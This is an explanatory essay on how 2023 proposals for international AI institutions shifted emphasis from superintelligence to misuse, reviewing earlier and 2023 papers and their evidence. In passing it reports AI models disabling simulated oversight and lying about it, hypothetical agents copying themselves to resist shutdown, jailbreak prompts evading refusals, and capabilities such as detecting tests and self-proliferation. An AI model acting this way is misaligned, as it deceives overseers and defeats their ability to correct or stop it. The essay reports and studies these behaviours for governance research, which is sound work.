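# From Superintelligence to Misuse: How Risk Was Reframed in the 2023 Proposals for International AI Governance

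## What is the difference between superintelligence risk and misuse of existing models?

International AI governance is the effort to get states to agree on rules for building and using artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies and some governments have proposed new international institutions for this, each based on a view of what could go wrong. Superintelligence risk comes from an AI that nobody has yet built, one so much more capable than people that they could no longer direct or stop it. Misuse of existing models happens when someone uses a chatbot already on the market to make a pathogen, break into a hospital's network or spread fabricated news. Proposals made before 2023 often started from superintelligence risk, but several influential ones that year started from misuse.

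### The terms

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks. For example, the large language model behind a chatbot can draft a letter, write a computer program and answer a chemistry question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose models with narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is, because newer models are more capable.

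Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though how many tasks and which people are disputed. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses a less demanding definition, which requires AGI to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. A system that could take over an entire ordinary office job, including the awkward parts, and then do the same in another office would be a fair example.

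Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and perhaps do so in a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain. Fortune (2025) defined superintelligence more loosely as AI that can outperform the whole of humanity at most cognitive tasks. These definitions differ, but the difference hardly matters for reading the 2023 proposals, because no system at the time met any of them. AGI-endpoint risk is the danger that people expect from AGI or superintelligence once somebody builds it.

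People can use a dual-use technology for both good and harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or help an intruder break in. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system, such as the intruder's break-in.

In a loss of control, the harm comes from an AI system acting against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot correct. An example would be an AI agent that copied itself to outside servers and blocked every attempt to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues think this would require three conditions at once: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and somebody deploys it where it has the access to do damage. Models have shown some of this behavior in laboratories. When instructed to reach a goal "at all costs", they have disabled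 simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time could not yet cause a loss of control, and found that experts disagreed widely about whether later ones would.

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful or dual-use task with an AI model than with the other resources they have, usually the internet. Suppose that 20 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory procedure using the internet alone, and that 30 of another 100 complete it using the internet and a model. The uplift is ten percentage points. The 30 successes alone would prove little, because 20 people would have succeeded without the model. An uplift study is an experiment of this kind, and researchers need the comparison group to tell a dangerous model from one that only repeats information available in any library.

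The evidence available for the two risks also differs greatly. Researchers can measure uplift, or how much an existing model helps its users, through laboratory experiments that compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who don't. Superintelligence does not exist, so the case for superintelligence risk has to rest on theory, forecasts and experiments with weaker systems.

### Timing, cause and object

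People who say that attention "shifted" from superintelligence to misuse may mean any of three changes. The first is in timing, as writers came to expect the harm now or within a few years rather than eventually. The second is in the cause of the harm, from the system itself to a person with bad intentions. The third is in what the rules would govern, from hypothetical models to existing ones.

The three differences often occur together, but not always. A dictator who used an obedient superintelligence to seize power would be committing misuse, but far in the future and with a system that is still hypothetical. Conversely, a chatbot that invents a drug dosage does harm today without anyone intending it. The cause is not always clear-cut either. Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, which would be both misuse and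 loss of control. They also separate out systemic risks, which are harms such as job losses that come from wide adoption of the technology rather than from a malicious person or a rogue AI.

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. It proposed an international authority over projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, but excluded today's systems because their risks were "commensurate with other Internet technologies". The post was therefore concerned with hypothetical systems roughly a decade away. It was less explicit about what would cause the harm, but it mentioned existential risk and the unsolved technical problem of making a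 superintelligence safe, which suggests that the concern was mainly the system itself rather than people misusing it.

A proposal can regulate existing models and still be meant to prevent the risk from superintelligence. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip). The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations as carrying systemic risk. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who were writing about extinction, proposed a treaty threshold of 10<sup>21</sup>, which is ten thousand times lower and which models on the market had long since passed. Their rule would cover existing models, but the harm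 they wanted to prevent was still in the future and would come from the AI system itself.

More computation in training tends to produce a more capable model, but developers cannot predict well which capabilities will appear, so a rule that applies only once a model is dangerous comes too late to prevent its creation. Inspectors can find and count chips before training begins, because chips are physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain. Supporters therefore treat a computing threshold as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve closer testing. As critics point out, the link between computation and danger is only an observed pattern. The threshold would also have to fall as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation.

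The same threshold would work just as well against misuse, and Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty aimed at both malicious use and loss of control. The systems a rule covers are therefore a poor guide to the risk that motivated it. Counting the proposals that regulate existing models would overstate how far concern had moved away from superintelligence, so the change has to be judged by the reasons the writers gave.

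### What an international institution for AI would do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, is one of two existing bodies usually taken as models for international AI governance. States set it up in 1957 in response to "deep fears and expectations" about nuclear technology, a phrase quoted in the International Business Times article *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material from civilian use to weapons. OpenAI's leaders sketched a similar inspectorate for AI, which would inspect large projects, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict how widely they may deploy a system. It would track computing power and electricity use much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

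Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) review published research and report what is known and with how much confidence. The panel has no inspectors and leaves policy choices to governments. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, describes the purpose of such a panel as creating a shared view of the facts, on which states can then act or negotiate. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, comes close to this pattern. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, and it contains no policy recommendations.

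Maas and Villalobos sort the proposals into seven types. Besides enforcement bodies and scientific panels, writers have suggested forums where states agree on norms, bodies that coordinate national regulation, emergency-response organisations, joint research laboratories, and schemes for sharing the benefits of AI. One institution can combine types. The IAEA, for example, has a dual mandate.

The choice of institution is tied to the choice of danger. A scientific panel needs a body of research to review, and Maas and Villalobos cite critics who doubt that AI has one. These critics argue that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international assessments, that there is less agreement about some AI risks than there was about the climate, and that companies restrict access to the data researchers would need. These difficulties are worst for future risks and milder for the misuse of a model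 that researchers can test today. An inspectorate needs something to inspect and a rule for deciding where to look. A threshold of computing power provides that rule whichever danger the inspectorate's founders fear most.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's editors (2025), and Scholefield and colleagues credit it with setting off an unprecedented wave of policy responses. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, describing it as less capable than people in many real situations but able to perform at human level on various professional and academic tests (quoted in Willison, 2023).

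The pause letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated eight days later, although Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the date that Bengio, Mila's founder, signed it. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI, among other measures.

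The letter warns first of propaganda and untruth, then of the automation of jobs, then of nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people, and finally of "loss of control of our civilization". Its references are just as varied, ranging from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of existing language models to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The signatories targeted the models that laboratories would train next, not GPT-4 itself. Much of the 2023 debate concerned such models, which did not yet exist but were closer than superintelligence.

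OpenAI published its post on superintelligence on 22 May. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, the best-known text of that spring. The statement is a single sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

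The sentence doesn't specify a cause, so it covers both a pandemic that somebody engineered with a chatbot's help and a superintelligence that escaped human control. Only the accompanying material is more specific. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use and misinformation among the "immediate AI risks" and distinguished them from the possibility that future AI systems would threaten human existence. According to the statement's preamble, people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the sentence was short partly to make that easier.

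At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments named both misuse and loss of control among the risks of frontier AI.

Both dangers were therefore discussed throughout 2023, often in the same document and by the same signatories. This leaves open how far the proposals for international institutions shifted from superintelligence to misuse, whether the shift was one of timing, cause or object, and why it happened. According to the evidence explanation, new findings showed that misuse was a real and near danger. If so, the findings should have come before the proposals and been strong enough at the time to persuade a careful reader, whatever later studies showed. According to the convenience explanation, writers emphasized misuse because governments would act on it more readily than on superintelligence. In that case, we would expect some of them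 to have kept worrying about superintelligence while they wrote to ministers about pathogens and hackers. Both explanations could be true, even of the same author.

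## What did international proposals before 2023 try to prevent?

Before 2023, people who wanted an international body for AI disagreed about what it should prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and a few international lawyers wrote about superintelligence. Others wanted an organization to deal with biased software, invasions of privacy and autonomous weapons, all of which already existed. By 2019 some researchers were covering both near and distant dangers in the same proposal. How far the 2023 proposals shifted therefore depends on which earlier ones we compare them with.

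The literature was also small. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a book chapter on how the world manages its largest risks, counts only a handful of studies on whether international law or the United Nations was fit to manage them.

### Superintelligence and the race to build it

Bostrom discusses international coordination near the end of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group, summarizes his argument, which begins with a race. If several teams are close to building a superintelligence and the first to succeed stands to gain far more than the rest, each has a reason to skimp on safety. Bostrom models a team's performance as its capability, including luck, minus a penalty for its safety precautions. If two teams are equally capable and take the same precautions, one can pull ahead by dropping some of them, and the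 other then has to do the same to catch up.

The post also points out a gap in this model. If precautions had only drawbacks, no team would take any, even without a rival. But the winner has to live in the world that its machine creates, so a team would often accept a lower chance of winning for a better world. In many versions of the model, then, a race leads to less safety than everyone would like, but more than the minimum.

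Bostrom expected collaboration to remove the reason to hurry, leave more time for considered responses and divide the gains more fairly. He thought a joint international project might need almost infeasible security, including near-total isolation from the outside world. Countries would find it easiest to agree early, while nobody knew who would benefit most, but few would bother until the project looked important. He therefore offered only a "common good principle" for the time being, that people should develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The harm in this argument comes from developers who cut corners, not from a criminal or terrorist who gets hold of a finished system.

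Miles Brundage, a policy researcher whose comments appear in the same post, objected that many of Bostrom's proposals assumed AI would be fairly easy to improve. He thought a secretive international project made less sense if building AI was "a long and incremental slog". He also thought "AI" was too broad a category for such planning, since the urgency of cooperation would depend on what people were building. The second objection looks especially good in hindsight, because the 2023 debate was about particular commercial models, each somewhat more capable than the last.

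*The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* (Castel and Castel, 2016) drew heavily on Bostrom and asked what international law could do about superintelligence. Castel and Castel feared a machine that would rewrite its own software until it far exceeded human intelligence, resist being turned off, and perhaps eliminate the human race. They thought this a real possibility by the end of the century. They expected a ban, the radical solution, to fail because the United States, China and Russia would all want the economic advantage. They preferred that all United Nations members develop superintelligence together, as groups of countries had done with the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project.

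They also wanted international law to treat superintelligence as the "common heritage of mankind", the status that the Law of the Sea gives to the deep seabed. No state or company could then claim it. Public and private organizations would need a license to work with it, and an international authority would supervise them. Programmers would also write human rights norms and the first two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into the machines.

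Castel and Castel admitted that superintelligence might not be "an absolute priority now", given nuclear weapons, climate change and gene editing. They found concern about it from Bostrom, three research institutes and a few well-known individuals, but could find no state or human rights organization that was unduly concerned. Governments were, however, already discussing lethal autonomous weapons, at expert meetings held in 2014 and 2015 by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Seven years before the 2023 proposals, then, there was already evidence that governments preferred to focus on dangers they could see.

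Verification looked much harder in 2016 than it did later. Castel and Castel doubted that anyone could enforce even a ban on autonomous weapons, because almost any engineer with a personal computer could work on them in secret. That objection is much weaker for frontier models, because training them takes chips that inspectors can count.

Tzimas, in *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle*, also approached international law through AGI and superintelligence, and thought their growing autonomy made them a historically unique challenge. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public policy and superintelligent AI*, called the prospect of superintelligent AI speculative and asked what good policy for it would have to achieve. They named four considerations that deserve more weight in this field than in others: efficiency, allocation, population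 and process.

### AI as one dangerous technology among several

Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed a broader treaty. His full proposal, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, covers bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. A short version, *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013), warned of catastrophes that could kill millions or even billions of people.

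Of the three, Wilson considered only bioengineering an immediate danger. In 2011 scientists had engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread easily among ferrets. Anyone could order custom DNA online for a few thousand dollars, and high-school students were entering synthetic biology competitions. Wilson thought AI was "nowhere near" the level at which it could cause a global catastrophe, but that unpredictable superintelligent AI might arrive within a few decades. He worried that a programming error could turn such a system against people, or that it would compete with them for scarce resources.

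Wilson's proposed treaty would have given a body of experts, modeled on the US Environmental Protection Agency, the power to require permits, set safety rules for laboratories, punish violators and ban a technology outright. The body would act whenever the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern", and the technology's supporters would then have to rebut those concerns. Laboratories above a certain level of danger would have to register internationally and open their records to inspectors. Even if nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, states would have to guard against the worst case, provided the cost was modest, for example by requiring a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controlled weapons. Governments could overrule the experts only by a majority or two-thirds vote.

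Wilson designed the treaty around dangers that nobody can demonstrate in advance. He had studied the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole. A US appeals court ruled that the plaintiff had no standing to sue because the alleged harm was too speculative. Wilson thought ordinary courts would treat any unlikely catastrophe this way, so he proposed either national "science courts" or an international court where citizens could bring such cases.

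Deliberate misuse, especially of biology, was already central to this proposal. Wilson wanted controls on DNA synthesizers and on publishing the genetic details of deadly viruses, in case terrorists or careless amateurs used them. He listed AI separately, though he mentioned that an advanced AI might one day use bioengineering to create new technologies, as one of several ways the three fields could merge. Ten years later, writers worried that a chatbot could help somebody make a virus. Part of the change in 2023 was that AI became a route to a danger that specialists had long considered near.

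Other work on catastrophic risk also put AI on a longer list. Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report on diplomacy, named nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other catastrophes from emerging technologies. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers*, urged UN members to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, as they already did on nuclear war and asteroids. (This Wilson is Nick, not Grant.)

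### A proposal based on present harms

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization to address problems that had little to do with superintelligence. Their examples were discriminatory decisions by software, threats to privacy, job losses, autonomous weapons and the "hacking" of personalized political advertising. They wrote that several of these were "already a reality". They mentioned an existential threat only twice, once as a question and once in a list of reasons to expect states to disagree.

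Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted their proposed organization to solve a legal problem, so their case for it did not depend on a catastrophe. AI's effects cross borders, so each country's rules affect the others, and anyone who works in several countries has to follow conflicting rules. Governments can't easily undo divergent laws once they have passed them, so Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted coordination to start before most national laws existed.

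Erdélyi and Goldsmith weighed formal, binding arrangements against informal ones in deciding how much power the organization should have. Some considerations favored binding rules. For example, violations would be hard to detect, and governments would be tempted to cheat for a competitive advantage. But states would be reluctant to hand over decisions about weapons and national security, and nobody yet understood the issues well enough to write a good treaty. The organization would therefore begin as an informal forum that issued non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards, and might gain enforcement powers later. When Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) revised the paper, they still described the task as getting the most benefit from AI at the least risk.

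Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposal is weak evidence for a shift away from superintelligence. If anything, the 2023 proposals that put bioweapons first focused more on catastrophe than theirs did.

### Governing near and distant dangers together

*UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* was the clearest attempt to combine the two concerns. Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, who studied existential risk and AI governance at Cambridge and Oxford, submitted it in 2019 to the panel of that name, which the UN Secretary-General had set up under Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. They divided AI's problems by date. The problems that already existed or would arrive within five years included cybercrime, cyberwarfare, computational propaganda, biased algorithms and surveillance. The later ones were mass unemployment, upsets in the military balance, and "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system as good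 as an average person at most cognitive and economic tasks. They said such a system could cause catastrophic damage, by accident or through "strategic misuse".

Kemp and colleagues wanted institutions to govern near-term and long-term AI issues "in tandem". They argued that the long-term effects could be far larger than any others, but that how governments handled the near-term problems would shape what they could do later. For the second point, they cited a 2019 article by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI.

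They proposed milder institutions than Wilson did, with no inspectorate and no power to ban anything. One would coordinate existing treaties, as the UN Environment Programme does with environmental ones. A scientific panel would assess AI's progress and effects every three years, and a UN research organization would build AI in the public interest.

Three of the same authors then asked whether one central body was a good idea at all. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, took no position on its powers. They suggested that it might cover a group of high-risk uses, such as cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and high-level machine intelligence, or else govern an input such as large-scale computing power. (They set the bar for high-level machine intelligence much higher than the 2019 submission had, at machines that do every task better and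 more cheaply than human workers.)

Cihon and colleagues looked for evidence in the history of other treaties. A central body can become so powerful that it influences other agreements. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization rules. Attending one organization's meetings also costs less than attending several, which matters to poorer countries and campaign groups. But central bodies take a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the round of talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

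A central body may also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. For example, negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Cihon and colleagues also thought that a badly designed central body might be worse than none, because it could survive for decades and block better ones.

An eleven-year timescale would be acceptable for a treaty on machines expected around the middle of the century, but not for one on propaganda that would arrive within five years. People who feared advanced AI also had a reason to work on nearer problems, because early choices tend to persist. Climate negotiators, for example, took the Kyoto Protocol's targets and timetables from the earlier treaty on the ozone layer, and most countries still frame their climate pledges that way. A researcher who cared mainly about high-level machine intelligence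 could therefore sincerely support rules on cybercrime, in the hope that the same institutions would later take on the bigger problem. This makes the convenience explanation difficult to test, because an emphasis on near dangers can be part of a plan to address distant ones.

Governments showed little interest even in mild proposals. Canada and France proposed an international scientific panel on AI in 2018, but the United States vetoed it at the G7 the following year. Negotiations moved to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the plan eventually became the Global Partnership on AI, according to *International AI Institutions*.

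### The 2018 report on malicious use

Misuse of AI had its own literature by this time. The main text, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) by Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, loosely defined malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It covered technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years.

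They sorted the threats into three categories:

- Digital security: criminals could train machines to hack, or to trick people into giving up passwords and money, as well as a person could or better.
- Physical security: a terrorist group could turn consumer drones into weapons.
- Political security: governments could use AI to watch, profile and repress their citizens, and propagandists could automate disinformation and aim it at chosen groups.

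The argument connecting these categories is mostly about cost. If software does work that used to need skilled people, attacks become cheaper, so more people can afford to carry them out and can go after more targets. Brundage, Avin and colleagues also expected new kinds of attacks, including ones that exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves, and they expected attacks in general to become more precise and harder to trace.

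Neither this report nor Kemp and colleagues' list of near-term problems had a separate heading for biological weapons. But in December 2018, an article in the *UN Chronicle*, a United Nations magazine, warned that AI was converging with biotechnology and genomics, and that such technologies were increasingly beyond the control of states and available to many different actors.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues thought malicious use would probably require "policy and other institutional responses". They asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. They also recommended borrowing methods from fields with more experience of the problem, such as computer security, and bringing more people into the discussion. They did not argue for a new international organization.

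These proposals were probably modest in part because the threats had so little in common. A program that writes fraudulent emails, the navigation software in a drone and a tool for faking videos come from different makers, and a rule for one does little about the others. Existing treaties and forums, however weak, also covered many of the threats. The Budapest Convention dealt with cybercrime, for example, and diplomats were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. Extending and connecting these arrangements made more sense than starting again, and Kemp and colleagues gave roughly that job to their coordinating body.

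Lack of evidence cannot fully explain why these proposals paid less attention to misuse than to superintelligence. Nobody had direct evidence about superintelligence either, and Castel and Castel still wanted an international authority to license it. The difference is that superintelligence could end civilization, and Wilson reasoned that even a small and uncertain chance of such a disaster may justify precautions. Societies recover from drone attacks and waves of online fraud, so anyone who wanted a global institution to prevent those would have had to show how much worse AI made them.

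The early proposals came before ChatGPT, when researchers had no capable general-purpose model that ordinary people could use. They therefore could not use one product to run an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people cause harm, on pathogens, hacking and propaganda alike. They could demonstrate the misuse of a single narrow tool, as some did in 2022 when they used drug-discovery software to design toxic molecules, but such a tool was useful mainly to specialists. OpenAI's GPT-2 was closer to a general-purpose model, and the company held back the full version for months in 2019 because it feared misuse. But GPT-2 could do little more than continue a piece of text, so the worry was mostly about fake news and spam.

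## Which risks did the 2023 proposals put first?

A small but influential group of 2023 proposals put misuse first. Their authors worked mostly at AI companies and universities, and many co-wrote several of the papers. Most of their proposed rules would have applied to the next generation of models, not to GPT-4 or other models already on the market. Other writers kept AGI and superintelligence at the center of their proposals throughout the year.

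The order in which authors list harms is only a rough guide to what worried them, because it can be arbitrary. The evidence they cite and the systems they want to govern often reveal more.

### A proposal that led with misuse

The clearest example is *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a July 2023 white paper in which Ho, Barnhart and colleagues asked which parts of AI governance need international bodies. Three of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI, and most of the others at universities.

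Their executive summary starts with benefits, because many of the societies that could gain most from advanced AI lack the resources and training to use it. They then warn that, without safeguards, "malicious actors" could misuse AI's capabilities in automated software development, chemistry and synthetic biology research, and text and video generation. In other words, they fear cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and disinformation.

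Ho and colleagues discuss accidents later, in the body of the paper. They observe that developers struggle to build systems that behave as intended in unfamiliar circumstances, and that as systems improve, people will also want to use them where a failure could do serious damage worldwide. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Ho's (2023) summary for Google DeepMind's website, follows the same order.

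Ho and colleagues' argument does not depend on superintelligence. The word appears only in the title of OpenAI's post, which they cite as one of several earlier proposals for a governance organization. They cite the *Statement on AI Risk* to support the point that accidents could have serious consequences. They cite it again, alongside a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", to show how much experts disagree. They treat extinction as an open dispute and do not base their case for new institutions on it.

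Even their longer-term worry is about who will have access to AI. They cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, abilities that only a few companies can afford today would eventually be cheap enough for many people to misuse. They think states might then consider controlling chips and other inputs, even though this would also hinder harmless uses.

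They describe four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would have experts assess opportunities and risks, much as the IPCC does for climate change.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states adopt them, and perhaps check compliance, by methods ranging from self-reporting to inspections of large data centers.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or build advanced models and give underserved societies access to them.
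- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access they need to make models more reliable and harder to misuse.

None of the four institutions is specific to misuse. An organization that sets testing standards could have models tested for knowledge of bioweapons or for a tendency to deceive. But misuse is a particular problem for the Collaborative, because a model powerful enough to defend countries against dangerous AI would also be dangerous if misused. Ho and colleagues thought the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

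### The evidence behind each harm

Ho and colleagues cite 51 works. These are the ones they offer as evidence of danger:

- **Chemical weapons:** the 2022 experiment in which researchers used drug-discovery software to design toxic molecules.
- **Biological weapons:** the 2021 paper on AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.
- **Cyberattacks:** a blog post from the security company CyberArk about using a chatbot to create polymorphic malware (malicious software that keeps changing its own code to avoid detection), and a forecast by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt of what language models might be like in 2030.
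- **Disinformation:** a news report about fake pictures of an explosion at the Pentagon, which somebody had probably made with AI, and a study by Josh Goldstein and colleagues of how propagandists might use language models.
- **Accidents:** two papers on unsolved technical problems in AI safety, a think-tank report on accidents, and the *Statement on AI Risk*.

None of these is an uplift study. The drug-discovery experiment showed what a specialist's tool could produce, but not whether a chatbot would help anyone make a chemical weapon. Ho and colleagues cite the AlphaFold paper, which is not about weapons, to show that AI can solve basic problems in synthetic biology. They draw the connection to weapons themselves.

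The evidence on chemistry and biology also comes from the wrong kind of system. Ho and colleagues wanted to govern "highly capable and general purpose" systems, but AlphaFold and the drug-discovery software are both narrow AI. Their evidence on cyberattacks was more relevant because CyberArk's researchers used a chatbot. Those researchers study malware professionally, though, so their demonstration doesn't show how much the same chatbot would help a beginner.

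The white paper does not cite the best-known biological exercise of the time, in which students at MIT used chatbots to find out how somebody might cause a pandemic. Emily Soice and colleagues published it in June 2023, a month before the white paper. Its authors were still adding references in June, including Steinhardt's forecast, so they probably had time to include it. The exercise was not an uplift study either, but it did involve beginners and general-purpose models. It is unlikely to have turned the white paper towards misuse, unless the authors knew of it and chose not to mention it. Those at Google DeepMind and OpenAI may also have known about internal tests that they could not cite.

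Ho and colleagues acknowledged how little research there was. They noted that the latest IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and that nothing comparable existed for advanced AI. They argued only that a governance organization might be valuable if advanced AI posed global risks of misuse and accidents, and if countries could not protect themselves by technical means alone.

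### Rules for models that did not exist yet

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, also gave more space to misuse than to loss of control. They wrote mainly about national regulation, with the United States in mind, but hoped that leading countries would later build an international regime for frontier models.

By "frontier AI" they mean general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. This is narrower than the usual meaning, since a model can be the most capable of its time and still be fairly harmless. They give four examples of dangerous capabilities:

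- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- carrying out cyberattacks that could cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

Only the last of these is about loss of control. But Anderljung and colleagues wrote that deployed models "do not yet appear to possess dangerous capabilities" severe enough to pose any of these risks. They noted that developers had tested for some of these capabilities, and cited OpenAI's account of GPT-4. Their most direct evidence therefore suggested no immediate catastrophe, but they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might be different. They gave three reasons for acting before anyone had shown that a model was dangerous.

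One risk the proposals put first was that a model's abilities can appear without warning. Particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved abruptly while overall performance rose smoothly. Critics think these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. If only a perfect answer counts, the scores don't show steady progress until the model gets everything right. Anderljung and colleagues replied that perfect answers are often what matters. For example, a smoother measure of a self-driving car's skill would not change whether it crashes.

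Safeguards are also unreliable. Users find prompts that get around a model's refusals, and developers often cannot tell what a request is for, because the same copywriting skill can serve an internal newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

The other reason was that models can spread beyond their developers. The most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people can misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model available only to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, users had posted it on several websites. Nobody can recall a model once it has been posted online, so people who worried about misuse wanted rules for models that did not exist yet.

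Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10<sup>26</sup> operations as one possible dividing line, which would have cost roughly $100 million or more in computing power alone. They thought requiring licenses for current systems could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. OpenAI's leaders had exempted these systems from their proposed authority for much the same reason.

Like Ho and colleagues, they cite the drug-discovery experiment as evidence on weapons, although their own rules would exclude such narrow tools. They argue that somebody who builds a program to find poisons can foresee the harm, so more specific laws should deal with it. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Daniil Boiko and colleagues, who connected a language model to the internet and to a remotely operated laboratory. In some cases the model accepted requests to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and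 chemical weapons. This is better evidence because it involves a general-purpose model, but it shows only which requests the model would accept and does not measure uplift.

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that defenders against cyberattacks might gain more than attackers if they could find and fix flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. They could cite indirect evidence from experiments for the risk of misuse, but for loss of control they relied mostly on theoretical arguments, such as those in Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

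The November 2023 revision of the paper cites the MIT exercise where it recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA screen for dangerous sequences. It does not include the exercise in its evidence that models could help with weapons.

### Tests for misuse and misalignment together

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed in May how developers might look for such capabilities. It defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption. It gave equal weight to misuse and to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend.

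"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" proposed that developers test both whether a model is capable of extreme harm and whether it is inclined to cause it. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it was misaligned. A tester who follows this rule does not have to decide whether misuse or misalignment is more likely.

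Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities. Several of them, such as hacking, persuasion and acquiring weapons, would be as useful to a criminal as to a rogue system. Others matter mainly if the system acts on its own. For example, "situational awareness" includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested, and "self-proliferation" includes its ability to break out of its local environment and copy itself elsewhere.

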